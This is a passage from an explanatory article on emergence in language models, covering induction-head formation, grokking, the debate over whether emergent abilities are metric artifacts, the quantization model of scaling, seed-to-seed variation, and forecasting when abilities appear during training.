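The researchers trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of frequency and reliability. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. An induction head copies what came next earlier in the text, so it is useful only if the same thing tends to follow again. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, although both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. Removing passages with repeated pairs from ordinary text made the heads develop more slowly but did not significantly change when they began to form.

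### How sudden the change is

Chen and colleagues found no abrupt trigger for the jump, such as a run of unusually repetitive text. The examples that most strengthened induction heads were spread evenly over training. When the researchers replaced the influential examples in a 100-step window during the jump with ones from earlier or later in training, the replacements worked about as well. The heads' scores continued to rise even when the model learned from only a random 5 percent of the examples in that window.

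They conclude that progress toward induction heads accumulates steadily until the model has seen enough text, and that repetitive examples make the heads form sooner. The masking experiment only partly supports this, because it covered a short window and the model had already learned from everything before that window.

In theory, steady accumulation can still produce a real discontinuity. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analyzed a one-layer network that learns only the previous-token step in *Phase Transitions in Attention*. They calculated which attention pattern a given amount of training data favors. With standard attention, whose weights add up to one, the favored pattern jumped at about 300 training sequences from nearly even to focused on the previous token. Physicists call this a first-order transition, like the freezing of water. With linear attention, which lacks that constraint,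 the focused pattern developed gradually.

The term "phase transition" applies literally to this toy network. Lavie and colleagues identify an order parameter and work out what happens as the network and its sequences become very large, the two things Zhao found missing from most such claims. However, their transition occurs as the dataset grows rather than during a single training run, and they have not extended the result to full language models.

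How sudden the jump looks in real models depends on which training checkpoints are examined. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) covers three models that use about a billion parameters per token. Each had at least three strong induction heads by about 6 billion training tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. The heads could have formed earlier, since Xu's previous Pythia checkpoint was at 1.1 billion tokens and OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion. The models also differ in data and design, so the comparison cannot show which difference affected the timing.

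Pythia's strongest induction head shows how long the change can take. At 0.5 billion training tokens, it attended to the right token no more than to others. At 1.1 billion it attended to that token about 4 times as much as to others, and at 6.3 billion about 172 times as much. For Pythia's settings, the formula by Aoyama and colleagues gives a start of about 0.8 billion tokens, which fits these measurements. This estimate and Xu's much higher one can both be right, because the formula estimates when the change began, while Xu's figure is for a checkpoint by which it was well advanced.

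Xu also found that between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, the number of independent ways this head's output varied rose from about 3 to about 27 by one measure. Like a progress measure, this number changed before the ability was visible. But it also rises in heads that go on to do other things, so it could not by itself have shown which ability was coming.

In a second change during training, many heads become attention sinks, which attend heavily to the first token whatever the text contains. In OLMo, the share of such heads jumped from 7 to 70 percent between 117 and 264 billion tokens, long after induction heads had formed. In OLMoE, it rose gradually and passed 50 percent by 419 billion tokens. In Pythia, the first sinks appeared at the same checkpoint as the induction heads, but the checkpoints are too far apart to separate the two changes. An abrupt shift in a model's attention patterns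 therefore does not necessarily mean that induction heads are forming.

The heads that do the copying also change during training. In each of the three models, only about a third of the heads that were in either the first or the final set of induction heads were in both. OLMoE's two strongest induction heads at 20 billion tokens had almost entirely lost their preference for the right token by the end of training, while other heads had developed the pattern.

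## Whether jumps in training explain jumps across model size, 2022 to 2026

Grokking and the formation of induction heads happen within a single training run, whereas researchers identify emergent abilities by comparing models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

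One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, at 13 billion parameters. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, scores rose at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

The horizontal axis of such plots is usually training compute, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Moving to the right can therefore mean a larger model, longer training or both. DeepMind trained its Gopher and Chinchilla models with similar amounts of compute, but Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters and trained on more text.

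The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how developers build and train the model. Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, although both used more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better data or a better design.

### Whether the metric creates the jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. As with the ten-digit answers described earlier, if each of *L* tokens is independently right with probability *p*, the whole answer is right with probability *p*^*L*. For a 20-token answer, raising *p* from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the exact-match score from about 1 percent to 36 percent, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls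 from 4 to 1. A small test makes the jump look sharper, since a model that averages 1 percent will often get every question wrong on a 50-question test.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On multiplication and addition problems with four- or five-digit answers, exact-match accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities identified there appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

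Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem when they found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answer was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance. But they noted that all-or-nothing scoring of long answers cannot explain jumps on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that choosing the most probable option is itself a threshold. When they rescored LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks using the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, its jumps disappeared.

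*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows that a smooth metric can also mislead. If four options are each correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, which is better because lower scores are better. Neither model's answers depend on the question. A Brier score can therefore improve steadily while a model is still learning to spread its probability across the options.

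Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities are artifacts, not that language models cannot have such abilities. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

The objection applies much less to the two best-studied jumps in training. Training loss shows a bump when induction heads form, and grokking lowers test loss as well as raising test accuracy. Loss has no threshold that could turn a gradual improvement into a jump. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured how much better Pythia models predicted a random sequence when it appeared a second time. The advantage rose from 0.02 nats after 1.07 billion training tokens to 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion.

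### From a jump in training to a jump in size

A jump during training could produce a jump across model sizes if its timing depends on size. Suppose an ability appears at step 200,000 in a small model, 150,000 in a medium one and 100,000 in a large one, and all three runs stop at step 143,000. Only the large model finishes with the ability. A plot of the ability against model size would show a jump, even though the smaller models would have gained the ability with more training.

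Induction heads form at about the same point in training at every model size above one layer, so they do not fit this pattern. Howe found the jump at the same checkpoint, less than 1 percent of the way through training, in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Every finished model is far past that point, so induction heads create no size threshold among ordinary language models.

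Ordinary one-layer models cannot form induction heads, however long they train, because they have no earlier layer for the previous-token head. The need for a minimum number of layers could therefore be another source of size thresholds. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task in which a transformer needs enough layers to solve a given difficulty level, and presents this as a strong counterargument to the view that emergence is a mirage. The result shows that a real size threshold is possible, but not that any of the benchmarks in Wei and colleagues' plots has one. PaLM's success on the 14 tasks suggests that the larger models did not fail those tasks for lack of parameters.

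### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues found better evidence that longer training and larger models can lead to the same transition. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve tasks about every 43 billion tokens. On eight tasks, including reading comprehension and trivia, scores improved from the start as the training loss fell. The other four tasks were English and Chinese versions of school and professional exams and of mathematical word problems. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then climbed.

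Scores for all three model sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. The 6-billion-parameter model passed the threshold during its long run, while models of the same size trained on at most 250 billion tokens stayed near chance on the four tasks. Someone comparing finished models could easily have attributed this difference to scale.

The result connects the two kinds of plot. With the amount of training data fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters *N* approximately as

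*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^*α*

where *L*∞ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, and *N*₀ and *α* are constants. If an ability requires a loss below *η*, it appears only in models larger than *N*₀ (*η* − *L*∞)^(−1/*α*). More data lowers the loss as well, so a smaller model with more training can acquire the ability too. This would explain why LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on the English exam questions.

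The threshold remained on both sets of exam questions when the researchers instead measured the probability of the right option, which also stayed flat and then rose. They did not repeat this check for the word problems, which they scored by exact match. Scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2, so the curves bend rather than jump suddenly as the curve for induction heads does.

Du and colleagues do not explain what changes inside a model at a loss of 2.2, or why four such different tasks share that threshold. They suggest a link to grokking, since a model may fit some patterns, such as addition, while still fitting the whole dataset poorly. But 93.4 percent of their documents appeared only once in training, whereas the grokking experiments repeated their examples. The threshold of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens, so it does not apply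 to other model families.

### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes how the overall loss could fall smoothly even if abilities appear suddenly. It supposes that a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, such as facts or simple algorithms, each of which the network has either learned or not. Networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and the *k*th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to *k*^−(*α*+1), a power law. Once a network has learned the first *n* quanta, the loss that it could still remove is proportional to *n*^−*α*. The total loss falls smoothly because there are so many quanta, even though the network learns each one suddenly.

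The same ordering would produce jumps with both model size and training time. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a larger network has room for more of them. Longer training would also add quanta that are useful less often, if a quantum that is useful half as often takes twice as many steps to learn.

Michaud and colleagues built a task with this structure from 500 versions of the odd-or-even problem, each using a different set of three bits out of 100. Some versions were much more common than others. During training, the loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, at different times for different versions, while the average loss fell smoothly. The loss on individual versions also dropped suddenly as they increased the number of parameters or the amount of data.

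The results on real text were less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of various sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several. They suggest that predicting most tokens draws on several quanta. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because any curve can be explained by assuming one quantum if it is sudden and many if it is gradual.

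### Chance differences between runs

Both accounts leave out the random seed. Du and colleagues treat models with the same loss as equally capable, but Zhao and colleagues found that ability varied widely between runs that differed only in seed. Besides the counting task, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of runs that mostly failed and one of runs that mostly succeeded.

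As size increased, the share of successful runs generally rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. With one run per size, a seed shows a jump when its runs move from the failing cluster to the successful one, while another seed may show a smooth trend because its runs stay in one cluster that slowly improves. There was also a real minimum size for high success, since highly successful runs appeared suddenly once models had three layers, or two heads per layer, which was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

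The clusters remained when the researchers scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a measure with no threshold, so they were not an artifact of exact-match scoring.

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights and continued training on mixtures of exam questions and news, with 80 seeds per mixture. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero on the exam test, while others scored at or above 25 percent, the level of guessing. The copies with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around or above that level. The loss on the exam questions was also clustered, but the training loss was not, so models with similar overall loss can differ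 in a particular ability.

Much of this split is about the answer format. The copies that scored near zero had not relearned how to give a valid multiple-choice answer, so their scores are weak evidence of what they knew. The copies also shared most of their initial weights, unlike models trained from scratch.

### Attention patterns as the bottleneck

The Pythia experiments by Baherwani and colleagues bring training steps, model size and seeds together. Besides copying a repeated sequence, the researchers tested three other tasks:

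- completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt
- continuing a numbered list
- identifying an indirect object, as when a sentence mentions Mary and John, says that John gave something away, and leaves the model to supply "Mary" as the recipient

The results resembled those for copying. The probability of the right token rose sharply during training, and the rise came earlier on average in larger models. This pattern can turn jumps in training into a jump across model sizes, and it appeared on a metric without a threshold.

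The tasks also help explain the conflicting findings on whether model size affects when induction heads form. Even small models learned early to complete a repeated word, the task closest to basic induction. Copying a whole string was harder. When the researchers trained their own 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps, the models learned to complete repeated words, but none learned to copy the string. Copying probably needs more than the first induction heads, so model size can affect when copying is learned even if it doesn't affect when those heads form.

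To find out what changed at the jump, Baherwani and colleagues transferred attention patterns backward in time:

1. They took the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and the checkpoint before it.
2. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded where each head attended.
3. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but made one head attend where its later version did. They repeated this for every head.
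4. They selected the 16 heads that raised the probability of the right token most, and replaced the attention patterns of these heads together.

This recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. For copying, the selected heads included one that attended to the previous token and another that attended to the token to be copied, and the model needed both. The earlier checkpoint kept its own weights, so the rest of the network could already do much of its part once the heads attended to the right places.

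The experiment is strong evidence that attention patterns were what the network had lacked, but the researchers selected and tested the heads on the same prompt, which makes a large effect more likely. The two checkpoints were also usually only 1,000 steps apart, so the result does not show how long the rest of the network had been ready.

Experiments on artificial tasks suggest why the patterns appear suddenly. In one, a one-layer transformer received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each depending on three of the originals. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly between them. In one drop that the researchers examined closely, two heads together began attending to the right positions for one output bit. When the researchers pushed attention toward the right positions, the flat stretches disappeared. In another task, which depended on a few positions in a long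 sequence, a model made no progress in 10,000 steps without this help but learned almost immediately with it.

Adding heads improved learning on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head separately searches for a useful pattern, so a model with more heads has more chances to find one. This could explain why larger models learn sooner, but the Pythia models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple. Nobody has shown that the jumps in Wei and colleagues' plots have the same cause.

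### Predicting when an ability will appear

Timing that varies with the seed may still be predictable once a run is under way. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) calls its results a direct counterexample to the claim that timing is random. It reports a formula, fitted to five Pythia models, that predicted when an ability would appear in six others from the formation of an earlier attention head. All six predictions were within 25 percent of the true time, with a median error of 5 percent. However, five of the six models had trained on a version of the same dataset with duplicates removed, and the test did not compare many seeds at one size.

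Howe compared 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in seed. Between steps 5,650 and 7,400, the models learned to copy repeated sequences. In each run, a previous-token head formed first, typically 975 steps earlier. The order in which the models formed this head almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned to copy. Howe then used a rule fixed in advance to predict a 300-step window in which a wider model would learn to copy, and the prediction was correct for all ten runs.

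The warning depends on knowing what the model uses the earlier head for. Howe also created an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten models on a version without the repetition needed to learn copying. The previous-token head formed in all ten, so the rule gave ten false alarms. These disappeared when the rule also required early signs of copying. For most benchmark abilities, researchers do not know which earlier component to watch.

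| | Grokking | Induction-head formation | Scale-based emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Training steps in one run | Training steps in one run | Size or training compute across separate models |
| What jumps | Test accuracy and test loss | Copying ability and the loss gap between early and late tokens, with a bump in training loss | Benchmark scores, and sometimes the probability of the right answer |
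| Do training examples repeat? | Yes, many times | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| Is the mechanism known? | In detail for modular addition | Yes, two heads working together | Partly for a few simple tasks, not for most benchmarks |
| Is the timing or scale predictable? | Roughly, in some small networks | Yes, from training settings or an earlier head | Not reliably before some model has the ability |
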